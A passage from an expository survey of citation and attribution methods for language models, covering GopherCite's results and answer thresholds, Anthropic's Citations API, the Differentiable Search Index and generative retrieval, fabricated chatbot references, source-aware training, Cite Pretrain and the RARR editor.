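The researchers repeated this loop several times, using each new model to produce more answers for rating. GopherCite's reward model also learned from the ratings of support, which gave it a more direct signal than WebGPT's reward model had. About a sixth of its comparisons came from a fact-checking dataset, and some of these compared a claim and its real evidence with the same claim and random sentences. But the researchers deliberately did not give the reward model the page that a quote came from, so that it would score answers from the same material as a human reader.

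### Results on ordinary questions

The main tests used questions from Natural Questions and ELI5. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the training data, then any for which some system lacked a rating. This left 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. The ELI5 questions all had a top Reddit answer that contained a link. Several raters judged each answer, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both supported and plausible.

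| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer and evidence | 83.5% | not tested |
| GopherCite, supervised, one attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, one attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| GopherCite, supervised, best of 64 | **80.0%** | 57.9% |
| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, best of n | 74.8% (n = 64) | **66.9%** (n = 16) |
| FiD-DPR, an earlier question-answering system | 58.3% | not tested |
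| Prompted Gopher, evidence matched to the answer afterwards | not tested | 42.1% |
| Prompted Gopher, constrained quote | not tested | 20.7% |

On Natural Questions, 80.0% means that 92 of 115 answers passed, compared with 96 of the human-written answers. With so few questions, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 6 points for their best Natural Questions result and 7 points for their best ELI5 result. They also chose n = 16 for ELI5 because it scored best among the values they compared, so 66.9% may be slightly too high.

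The best results on both datasets depend heavily on reranking. Choosing among 64 attempts raised the supervised model's score by about 30 points on Natural Questions and 21 on ELI5. Reinforcement learning helped when the model had only one attempt, but on Natural Questions it did no better than supervised training once the system could choose among many. Menick and colleagues suggest this happened because reinforcement learning made the attempts too similar and because it trained on four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

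The last two rows show how little an exact quote is worth by itself. Before any training, Gopher with constrained decoding produced exact quotes, but only 20.7% of its answers were supported and plausible. A cruder method, which took the sentences most similar to an answer that Gopher had already written, scored twice as high. (The cruder method also had eight attempts to choose from, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

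Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the human-written ones 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to the Reddit answers 42.9% of the time on ELI5. Some raters chose based on style, and one commented that the two answers often gave much the same information in different words.

### Declining to answer

The system can also use the reward model to decide when to decline a question. If the best of the 64 answers scores below a threshold, it can reply "I don't know". The developer sets the threshold, which determines the share of questions the system attempts, known as its coverage. At 70% coverage, more than 90% of the attempted answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. Declining by reward score worked better than declining by the probability the language model assigned to its answer.

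These figures also show what the system gives up. Take 100 questions from each set, and treat the results at 70% coverage as exactly 90% and 80%:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, answer 70% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, answer everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, answer 70% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, the threshold removes 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. More than half of the answers it throws away would have been fine. On ELI5 it removes 19 bad answers and 11 good ones, which is a much better bargain. In general, if quality is q when the system answers everything, and q′ when it answers a share c of the questions, then

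share of good answers among those declined = (q − c × q′) / (1 − c)

This gives about 57% for Natural Questions and 37% for ELI5.

Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If a good answer scores +1, a refusal 0 and a bad answer −L, the threshold improves the total score on Natural Questions when 63 − 7L is greater than 80 − 20L, which means L is above about 1.3. For ELI5, L only has to be above about 0.6. People might reasonably prefer a system that always answers for trivia questions, but probably not for a pharmacist's work.

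Menick and colleagues point out that GopherCite with the threshold beats the human score of 83.5% on Natural Questions, although the human-written answers covered every question. People would presumably also do better if they could skip the hard ones, but the researchers left the comparison under those conditions to later work.

### Supported answers that are false

The researchers also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. One group of raters judged each claim with its quote, as in the main tests. In a separate test, raters saw the claim without its quote, beside a list of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and whether it was informative.

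| | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gopher | not tested | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

In tests on the same GopherCite answers, 59.3% were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible without being truthful. Search and quotation didn't make the model noticeably more truthful than plain Gopher, which avoided some falsehoods by evading the question. GopherCite learned to always give a direct answer, and the researchers didn't report how the "I don't know" threshold would have affected these results.

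When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible.

These two aren't quite cases of a model repeating a false source. The Red Bull page accurately reports the slogan. It doesn't say that anyone grows wings, so a strict AIS rater would probably reject the answer. Judging from their comments, the GopherCite raters also seem to have known the answer was false. Their instructions were to reject such answers, but the training examples hadn't included metaphors or fiction.

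Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in requiring GopherCite to quote a source. Probably no web page denies that Red Bull causes wings to grow, so the model can only quote the slogan, even though the question would be easy to answer with common sense. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because it could quote one of the many articles that debunk the 10% myth.

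TruthfulQA is adversarial, so its figures are weak evidence of how often this happens with ordinary questions. But they show that the supported-and-plausible rating can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

### How an exact quote can mislead

GopherCite's answers to ordinary questions include less exotic examples. Asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from, it replied "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska", copied from a seller's description of its own fish. The quote is exact and the page may well be honest, but the answer applies a claim about one company's salmon to all wild sockeye, and raters accepted it.

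The raters also passed a GopherCite answer that microwaving food might help it keep its nutrients. The answer left out the qualification "in some cases", which a careful reader could notice because it appears in the quote. Finding a qualification in the next paragraph of the page would require opening the page, which the raters were told not to do.

Whether a quote supports an answer can depend on the heading above it. One of the pages used to prompt Gopher lists the extreme points of Europe twice, first including islands and then for the mainland alone. The southernmost point is on a Greek island in the first list and in Spain in the second, so a verbatim quote from the first list would give the wrong answer to a question about mainland Europe. The researchers' example answer avoids this error by quoting the heading "Mainland Europe" along with the Spanish entry.

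As with WebGPT, answers that cherry-pick evidence can still score highly. GopherCite's limit of one quote per claim probably makes this worse, since a single passage can't show that sources disagree. Some true claims also have no short quote to support them. For example, to show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to check every president's occupations.

Later work has measured how well models choose the passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small open models attach a document number and an exact quote to each claim. They scored each quote from 0 to 100 for its overlap with the passage that contains the evidence. Constrained decoding can prevent a model from inventing text, but it doesn't ensure that the model quotes the relevant sentence. It raised Qwen3-8B's score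 from 12.8 to 55.1 on a set of general questions, but lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 28.8 to 20.8 on biomedical questions.

The biomedical questions came with five documents on average, and 81.8% of citations went to the first two. A document's position in the list seems to have influenced whether it was cited, and checking the wording of the quotes would not detect this.

### Citation features in developer APIs

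In January 2025, Anthropic added a feature that does the mechanical part of GopherCite's work, attaching verbatim quotes to answers, to its commercial API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, notes that developers could already build something similar, but only with elaborate prompts and a lot of code.

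According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer supplies the documents and the system splits them into sentences. Claude writes its answer and marks which sentences support each part, using an internal format hidden from the reader. Software converts these marks into positions in the document and copies the text from there. Both this method and GopherCite prevent misquotation, but GopherCite's model has to generate the quote itself, with its output restricted to the source text, while Claude only has to identify the sentences.

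In the documentation's example, the whole document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the developer asks for the two colours. The response contains:

| Claude's text | Cited text | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | The grass is green. | 0 | 20 |
| blue | The sky is blue. | 20 | 36 |

The positions count characters from zero, and the end position is the first character after the citation. A developer's program can extract characters 0 to 19 and highlight them for the reader. For PDFs, the response gives page numbers instead, and a scanned PDF without readable text can't be cited. AWS's *DocumentCharLocation* describes a similar format for Amazon's Bedrock service.

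Anthropic guaranteed in the May 2026 version of its documentation that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", which means that the cited passage exists. Anthropic (2025) quotes one customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that invented sources and formatting errors fell from 10% to zero. This is a testimonial, but such a system should eliminate that kind of error. Anthropic also claims that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves, but this figure comes from internal tests and doesn't measure how many citations fail to support their claims.

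The guarantee doesn't cover Claude's own sentences. If Claude wrote "red" and pointed to the sentence about green grass, the pointer would still be valid. The API also doesn't guarantee that every claim will have a citation, so Anthropic advises developers who extract data this way to check that each value has at least one. Developers are also responsible for the documents. The example request describes its document as trustworthy, but the system can't verify that.

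A valid pointer can also leave out context that a reader needs. When Willison asked about trends in one of his articles, Claude wrote that many organizations had passed the "GPT-4 barrier". The cited passage, characters 288 to 531, begins "I'm relieved that this has changed completely". "This" refers to something earlier in the article, so a reader who sees only the citation has to guess what changed.

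Menick and colleagues rewarded GopherCite for claims that agree with the accompanying quotes, but wrote that they had made no attempt to ensure that a quote was the reason for the claim. Anthropic made a stronger claim when it launched citations for Claude, describing them as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". The mechanism doesn't establish this, since Claude could cite a sentence that matches what it would have written anyway.

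## The Differentiable Search Index: naming a document without searching

WebGPT and GopherCite rely on a commercial search engine to find pages, but the Differentiable Search Index (DSI) does not. Tay and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to take a question and output the identifier (docid) of a document that answers it. The model learns during training which docid goes with which document and stores this mapping only in its weights, so DSI keeps no inverted index or document vectors.

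The index is "differentiable" because the standard method for training neural networks can adjust all of it. Adding documents to the index requires training the model further. The model answers a query by generating a docid much as it would generate a word, so researchers call the general approach generative retrieval.

### Learning documents and questions together

Training mixes two kinds of examples. An indexing example gives the model the first 32 tokens of a document, perhaps two dozen words, and trains it to output the docid. A retrieval example does the same with a question and the docid of the article that answers it. If the collection contained an article on the invented lighthouse at Carrow Head, with the docid 317412, the examples might include these:

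| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | "Carrow Head lighthouse is a lighthouse on the northern side of the bay…" | 317412 |
| Retrieval | "who built the lighthouse at carrow head" | 317412 |

After training, the model should also output 317412 for a question it has never seen, such as when the lamp went electric.

The model's performance depended heavily on how it was trained. Training it on indexing first and then retrieval gave mediocre results, while mixing in about 32 indexing examples for each question worked well. In one set of tests on 86,000 articles, the model ranked the right article first for 13.5% of questions. This fell to 0% when the indexing examples were removed, or reversed so that the model had to produce the text from the docid. Accuracy also dropped substantially when the model was given more than 64 tokens of each document. Extracts from random places in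 a document were hard to learn from, because the model had to connect one docid with many different texts.

### Three kinds of docid

The simplest docid is atomic, meaning that each document gets one new token of its own in the model's vocabulary. The model scores all of these tokens in a single step:

O = softmax([W_tokens ; W_docs]ᵀ h_last)

Here h_last is the vector that the model computes from the question. W_tokens contains a set of weights for each ordinary token, and W_docs contains one for each document. Multiplying a document's weights by h_last gives the document a score s, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

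p(document j) = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

If the collection had only three documents, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Sorting the scores ranks the whole collection at once.

This is closer to a dual encoder than it looks, since both multiply a question vector by a vector for each document. But a dual encoder can handle a new document immediately because it computes the document's vector from its text, whereas DSI has to learn the vector by training.

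A naive string docid is an arbitrary number, such as 48213, that the model writes out as text, which needs no extra weights. Because the digits carry no meaning, document 48213 might be about a lighthouse and 48214 about a footballer, and getting the first four digits right doesn't help the model predict the fifth.

Semantic docids are also strings of digits, but similar documents share their first digits. To assign them, Tay and colleagues turned each document into a vector with a small language model, then sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each group's number became the first digit of its documents' docids. They split any group of more than 100 documents into ten again to get the next digit, and repeated this until no group had more than 100. They then numbered the documents within each final group arbitrarily.

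The largest collection had 228,000 articles. If every split were perfectly even, the Carrow Head article would get its docid like this:

| Documents in the group | What happens | Docid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 228,000 | The article falls into group 3 of 10 | 3 |
| 22,800 | Group 1 | 31 |
| 2,280 | Group 7 | 317 |
| 228 | Group 4 | 3174 |
| 23 | The group is small enough, and the article gets the number 12 | 317412 |

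Group 3 might consist mostly of buildings and group 317 mostly of lighthouses, though nobody chooses these topics and real groups are messier.

To answer a question, the model writes a string docid one piece at a time, so a wrong first digit would lead it to the wrong tenth of the collection. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial docids as candidates. Suppose the model gives a first digit of 8 (ships) a probability of 0.5 and 3 (buildings) a probability of 0.4. If the best completion has a probability of 0.1 after 8 and 0.7 after 3, the full docids have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.28. Beam search then ranks the docid beginning with 3 higher, even though 8 was the more probable first digit.

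Tay and colleagues did not restrict the model to existing docids, so it could write a string that belongs to no document. Pradeep, Hui and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?* that fewer than 1 in 20 outputs were of this kind. A program can prevent them entirely by blocking every digit that doesn't continue a real docid, much as GopherCite's program blocks words that aren't in the source.

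### Results on Natural Questions

Tay and colleagues tested DSI on Natural Questions, in which each question comes with the Wikipedia article that answers it. They compared it with a dual encoder built from the same T5 models and with BM25, a long-established formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. The table shows the share of questions for which each system ranked the right article first. The neural systems all have 11 billion parameters.

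| System | 10,000 articles | 86,000 articles | 228,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12.4% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Dual encoder | 22.1% | 24.1% | 24.3% |
| DSI, atomic docids | 39.4% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| DSI, naive string docids | 46.7% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| DSI, semantic docids | **48.5%** | 26.9% | **40.4%** |

(The paper's introduction gives 12.4% for the smallest dual encoder on 10,000 articles. The full results give it 16.2%, and 12.4% is BM25's score.)

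The largest collection, NQ320K, produced the headline result of 40.4% against 24.3%. The other two kinds of docid did slightly worse there than the dual encoder. Scores for atomic docids on this collection also varied erratically with model size: 20.7% with 250 million parameters, 11.6% with 800 million and 28.1% with 3 billion. The researchers had trouble training these models reliably. Comparing scores across a row of the table is risky, because the three collections use different questions and the largest came with far more of them for training.

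DSI's lead over the dual encoder is also smaller for the top ten results than for the first result alone. The right article was in the top ten for 70.3% of questions using DSI with semantic docids and 67.3% using the dual encoder. The top-ten figure matters in the many search systems where another program reads those results and chooses among them.

The researchers also trained the model on indexing examples alone, without any questions. On the largest collection, atomic docids did best, at 25.1%, compared with 16.9% for a dual encoder trained to recognize similar sentences. Semantic docids fell to 13.9%, barely above BM25. So the 40.4% depended heavily on hundreds of thousands of questions that people had already matched to articles.

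An appendix to the paper further weakens the headline score of 40.4%, which was measured at the model's best moment. As DSI indexes new batches of documents, it forgets earlier ones until training returns to them. The articles for the test questions were grouped at the end of the training list, and the shuffling was too limited to spread them out. Test scores therefore rose just after the model had indexed those articles and fell as it moved on to others. At the low point, the same model scored 12.2%. The paper offers the average of the two scores, 26.3%, as an estimate for articles spread evenly through training.

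On that estimate, DSI's lead over the dual encoder in ranking the right article first falls from 16 points to 2. DSI's average for the top ten is 50.2%, well below the dual encoder's 67.3%. The work still showed that a model can retrieve documents from its weights, which was its main aim, but it's weak evidence that DSI is better than a dual encoder.

### What a correct docid leaves unchecked

DSI carries out only one step of attribution, linking a question to a document. It writes no answer, so there is no statement to check against the document. A reader who asks when the lamp at Carrow Head changed gets the document number 317412 and still has to open the article to find the year. To produce a cited answer, a developer would have to add a second model that reads the document and writes from it.

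The model may also never have processed the sentence that contains the answer, because indexing used only the first 32 tokens of each document. If the article first mentions electric light in its ninth paragraph, the indexing examples would not include that detail. The model could still output the right docid, because the article's opening words and the question both mention the lighthouse. That overlap is a good reason to open the article, but it isn't evidence about the year.

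Pradeep and colleagues found that a model can go a long way without any document text at all. They trained models only on questions and docids from a version of Natural Questions with 110,000 documents, and these models ranked the right document first about half of the time. Adding the openings of the documents raised this to about 60%. Nearly every document in that collection had at least one training question, so the model could learn what people ask about a document without seeing what is in it. (Tay and colleagues got 0% without indexing, perhaps because their test had fewer than one training question per article.)

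The main difficulty for DSI was matching questions to documents rather than memorizing the documents. The largest model with semantic docids produced the right docid 92% of the time when given the opening of an article, but at best 40.4% of the time when given a question about it.

### Scaling to 8.8 million passages

228,000 articles is a tiny number compared with the web. Pradeep and colleagues ran the first test on millions of documents, using MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages with real search queries. They scored systems by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on to tenth place. These points are averaged over all queries and, here, multiplied by 100.

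On the full collection, the original DSI method scored 0.0 with atomic docids, 3.1 with semantic docids and 7.5 with naive strings. People had matched queries to only 5.8% of the passages, so most had no training question. To fill the gap, another model wrote 40 questions for each passage. Training on these synthetic questions alone worked best, so the most successful models were not trained on the text of the passages.

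| | 100,000 passages | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with a human training question | 92.9% | 51.6% | 5.8% |
| Small generative model, synthetic questions, atomic docids | 80.3 | 55.8 | 24.2 |
| Dual encoder | 83.2 | 60.7 | 34.8 |
| BM25 with synthetic questions added to the passages | 80.4 | 56.6 | 27.2 |

Generative retrieval nearly matches the dual encoder on the smallest collection but falls well behind on the largest. Word matching with synthetic questions also beats it at every size and needs much less compute. On 8.8 million passages, the best generative model, with about 3 billion parameters and naive docids, scored 26.7. A version with 11 billion parameters scored only 24.3, so limited model capacity can't be the whole explanation. Semantic docids, which did best in the original paper, did worse than arbitrary numbers here. Pradeep and colleagues suspect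 that the strings had become too long and the clusters too crude.

Atomic docids have a problem of their own, which follows from the softmax formula. W_docs holds a full set of weights for each document. The small T5 model works with vectors of 768 numbers, so 8.8 million passages need

768 × 8,800,000 ≈ 6.8 billion weights

on top of the 220 million the model started with. These weights buy no extra ability to understand questions, and the number grows in direct proportion to the collection. For 200 million pages it would be about 154 billion. On the other hand, an atomic docid takes a single step to produce, while a string takes several and beam search multiplies the work. The 7-billion-parameter atomic model needed only about a tenth of the computation per query of the 3-billion-parameter model with naive docids.

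### Adding new documents

DSI is also harder to update than a dual encoder. A developer can add a page to a dual encoder's index by computing one more vector, but adding one to DSI means training the model further, which interferes with what it learned before. In *DSI++*, Mehta, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 50,000 documents and then added five batches of 10,000, training only on the new ones each time. At first, the model's accuracy at matching the original documents to their docids dropped by about 25 points. After all five batches, accuracy on the earlier documents had fallen by an average of 75 points from its best level, and larger models forgot just as badly.

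The forgetting happens even without new documents. While a model was learning a fixed set of 50,000 documents, its answers for about 88% of them changed from right to wrong at least once. The same instability produced the peaks and troughs in the original DSI results.

Mehta and colleagues tried two ways to reduce forgetting. The first was a training method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm, and it raised the share of documents that the model never forgot by 12 percentage points. The second trained a model to write questions about the old documents, then mixed those questions into the training on new ones. With both, the system needed a sixth of the training updates that retraining from scratch would take. The two methods reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it, and a dual encoder would presumably still suit a news site that adds pages every minute better.

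### Generative retrieval in 2025 and 2026

Dual encoders have to compress each document into one vector and compare it with the query by a simple multiplication. In *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a large enough generative model should in theory avoid some of the limits this creates, but they also find that generative retrieval doesn't consistently outperform dual encoders in practice.

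The largest test so far is *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the search company Octen, which describes a model with 4 billion parameters that covers 201 million web pages. Each page has a docid made of two numbers between 0 and 65,535, and similar pages tend to share the first. This is a semantic docid with two very wide levels instead of several narrow ones. It needs about 131,000 new tokens, while atomic docids would need 201 million. A program restricts the model to a list of combinations that belong to real pages. To delete a page, the developer only has to remove its combination from the list.

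Octen tested the model on navigational queries, in which someone types a few words to reach a particular page, such as "nyt connections" for the *New York Times* puzzle. The model ranked the right page first for 59.6% of this traffic, against 46.5% for a dual encoder helped by data on past clicks. When the number of pages grew from 2 million to 201 million, the generative model's score fell by 4.7 points and the dual encoder's by 22.2.

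These results seem to overturn the pessimism of 2023 for only one kind of search. The company evaluated its own product, using click records that outsiders cannot inspect. The model did best on new wordings of requests for popular pages, while the dual encoder was still better on rarely visited pages. Popular pages have many training examples, and Xu and colleagues conclude that how often a page appears in training matters more than the model's size.

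Octen built each docid from the page's web address and up to five popular queries that led there, without any text from the page, and trained the model on the same material. This is the most important detail for attribution. Such a model could learn that people who ask about Carrow Head click on the museum's website, but not whether the museum gives the year as 1931 or 1934.

### Asking a chatbot for its references

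Unlike DSI, a chatbot without web access can write an answer and add references, but its developers never trained it to connect facts with documents. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, describe the test in which only 14% of ChatGPT's references existed. They asked the GPT-3.5 version 160 questions from agricultural scientists and crop growers, and requested evidence such as articles or Wikipedia pages. The assessors, who included an agricultural scientist, then tried to find every reference.

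Of the 450 references, 385 were invented but convincing. The journals were often real and well regarded, and the volume and issue numbers matched the year. The named authors were often real researchers, though some worked in medicine. The articles themselves did not exist, and a reader would have to search for the titles to discover this.

Most of the references that did exist were Wikipedia pages, probably because their titles are easy to guess and not because the model remembered Wikipedia's contents better. A page's title is usually just the name of its subject, so a model that has written an answer about soil pH can guess that there is a page called "Soil pH".

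The researchers then checked whether 50 existing references supported what ChatGPT claimed about them. Five did so fully, six partly and 39 not at all. Of the answers that came with the five fully supportive references, three were wrong and two were only partly right. One reference was a journal article with excellent evidence on how phosphorus affects carbon in the soil, but ChatGPT's answer ignored that evidence, barely mentioned the subject of the question, and was wrong.

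These questions were specialized, and newer models remember much more, but naming a source from memory is still unreliable. In Octen's 2026 test, the best of several leading language models named the right page for only 37.5% of navigational traffic when it had to recall the address. Those were mostly pages that many people visit, so they should be easier to recall than an article on soil phosphorus. (Systems with web search sometimes give invalid links too, for different reasons.)

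### Training a model to cite what it learned

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) put document identifiers into a model's training text to try to teach it which document each fact came from. They wanted the model to answer a question from memory and then name the training document where it had learned the answer.

To control what information the model had, the researchers made up 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of the people's surnames, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston became "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of the documents. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer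 questions with a citation, and tested it on the other half.

The identifier's position made a great difference. Placing it once at the end of a document gives the model the same task as DSI's indexing: producing the identifier after reading the text. The model learned this but couldn't use it to cite individual facts, presumably because it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, but it lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting normal prose. A compromise was to place the identifier at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

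With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. It named the right document for 47.3% of those answers, so it gave both a correct answer and a correct source for about 42% of all questions. With random eight-digit identifiers, the share of correct answers with the right document fell to 39.8%. When two questions concerned different people with the same surname, the model's lists of ten likely documents hardly overlapped, so it wasn't just guessing from surnames.

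Each fact in the artificial data had one source, so a correct identifier named the document where the model had learned it. On the web, the year a real lighthouse was converted might appear on fifty pages, and a model could cite any of them without having learned the fact there. Khalifa and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and list the artificial data and the small model among its limits.

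### Cite Pretrain: the same idea on real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real text, combining Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers with invented documents that no model could have seen. They used titles as identifiers, and a program restricted citations to titles in the collection. As with Octen's docids, this guarantees that the cited document exists.

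The researchers compared two ways of teaching a model to cite. Passive indexing adds a document's title to the end of its text. Active indexing also trains the model on synthetic questions and answers. Some questions name a document and ask about a fact in it. Others draw on several documents, and the answer cites a title for each statement. The synthetic text was about seven times as long as the original collection.

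The table compares the citation precision of a 7-billion-parameter model with that of GPT-4.1, a much larger model that received three examples but no special training. The last two columns show each model's score for answer correctness, which the researchers measured differently for each kind of document.

| Source of the questions | Precision, passive | Precision, active | Precision, GPT-4.1 | Answers, active | Answers, GPT-4.1 |
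|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 52.7 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 29.6 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 93.0 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested | 31.9 | not tested |

Active indexing is clearly better than passive indexing, but even at its best score, about two out of three citations failed. For papers and invented documents, the researchers counted only one document as correct for each question, so some of the failures may have been acceptable sources. Limiting a model to real titles stops it from inventing references, but it can still often cite documents that don't support its answers.

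GPT-4.1's zeros overstate its weakness at citing sources. It could write any title, and a language model had made up titles for some of the web pages, which GPT-4.1 had no way to learn. On scientific papers, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for its answers and 0.0 for citing the papers they came from. This result is better evidence that a model can answer questions on a subject well without being able to name a source.

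Huang and colleagues also checked whether their model was guessing titles, as ChatGPT may have done with Wikipedia. They trained a version only on the invented documents and ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each question and answer. The right title ranked 208th on average. The model's precision was 55.9% when the right title was among the easiest to guess and 40.0% when it was among the hardest, so guessing helped, but the model kept most of its precision when guessing was difficult.

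Another test on the invented documents shows the gap between memorizing a document and citing it. After passive indexing, a model shown a full document named its title 27.0% of the time. Repeating the training raised this to 74.6%, but lowered the model's accuracy at naming the source of its own answer from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the model named the title of a document it was shown 95.2% of the time and the source of its own answer 54.2% of the time. DSI had a similar gap between recognizing an article's opening and finding the article from a question.

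Citing from memory avoids the extra computation of retrieval. Huang and colleagues estimate that a typical retrieval system has to process about 130 times as much input for each question. When they varied the quality of the retriever, citations to retrieved documents were better than citations from memory if the retriever was good, but worse if it was poor. A system that could use both retrieved documents and its own memory generally did best.

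## RARR and Attributed QA: finding sources for a finished answer

A post-hoc attribution system looks for sources after an answer is finished. RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), described by Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), also corrects the answer where the sources contradict it. RARR needs only the finished text, so a developer can apply it to any model's output without retraining the model.

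### One correction, step by step

One of the test passages states that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th central pay commission. Its other sentence says that the commission "was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016". The commission actually reported in 2015. RARR works through the passage like this:

1. PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters, reads the passage and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking. One might be "When did the 7th central pay commission submit its report?" PaLM does this three times, and RARR keeps all the questions.
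2. Google Search returns five pages for each question. A program cuts the pages into extracts of four sentences, and a smaller model picks the most relevant extract. Here, RARR finds one that dates the report to 19 November 2015.
3. PaLM writes down the answer that the passage implies (2016) and the answer that the extract implies (2015), then judges whether they agree. If they do, RARR leaves the passage alone and moves on to the next extract.
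4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the passage, so "2016" becomes "2015". RARR rejects an edit if it changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.
5. RARR returns the revised passage with an attribution report of up to five extracts, chosen to cover as many of the questions as possible.

PaLM learns these tasks from a few worked examples in its prompt. Step 3 was important because without it, PaLM edited the passage to fit every extract, even irrelevant ones. For example, one passage said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. An extract described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general, and PaLM changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

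### Attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues score a revision in two ways. The first, attribution, is the share of its sentences that the report fully supports, according to human raters who apply AIS to each sentence. One of the two sentences in the pay commission passage was already supported, so the revision raises the passage's score from 50% to 100%.

Preservation measures how much of the original survives. Raters decide whether the revision completely keeps the original's intent, which counts as 1 or 0. The researchers multiply this by a measure of how little the text changed:

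preservation = intent × max(1 − edits / length of the original, 0)

Here "edits" is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The pay commission passage has 131 characters and RARR replaced one, so its preservation is 1 × (1 − 1/131), or about 99%.

An editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the passage with a page from the search results, since every page supports itself, or 100% preservation by changing nothing. The researchers therefore combine attribution (A) and preservation (P) into their harmonic mean, 2AP / (A + P), which is low if either score is low.

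An earlier editor called EFEC shows a milder version of the first trick. It cut the pay commission passage down to the statement that the commission was created in 2014. The evidence fully supports that statement, but the revision left out the judge and the report and scored 0% for preservation.

### Results against other editors

The researchers compared RARR with EFEC and with the research step of LaMDA, a Google chatbot that drafts a reply, searches, and then revises the reply. They used 150 test passages of each kind. LaMDA gathers its own evidence, so its starting scores differ.

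| Passages | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% | **48.3%** | 16.0% | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | **90.0%** | **57.0** |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | **51.7%** | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | **92.6%** | **45.9** |
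| Replies in a conversation | EFEC | 13.2% | **48.7%** | 39.7% | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0% | 27.1% | 21.3% | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | **95.6%** | **41.5** |

RARR has the best combined score on all three datasets because it is the only editor that reliably preserves the original meaning. On attribution alone, EFEC has the highest score on all three. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors RARR, since EFEC was trained on single sentences and LaMDA was not developed to preserve a draft.

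A more serious problem is that more than half of the sentences in every set lacked full support even after RARR edited them. The researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported every sentence, and still preserved 88% of the text. So a good editor could get far more sentences fully supported without rewriting much.

Part of the shortfall comes from the search, which works best for distinct names and events. It works poorly for claims so obvious that nobody writes them down, such as that video games need electricity. On summaries of news stories, attribution fell slightly, from 18.3% to 16.9%, when scored by a model instead of the raters. Many of those stories concern little-known people, and a search can easily return a page about someone else with the same name. RARR also tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence either way. Some of these claims don't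 need a source, but RARR should have deleted the ones that were made up.

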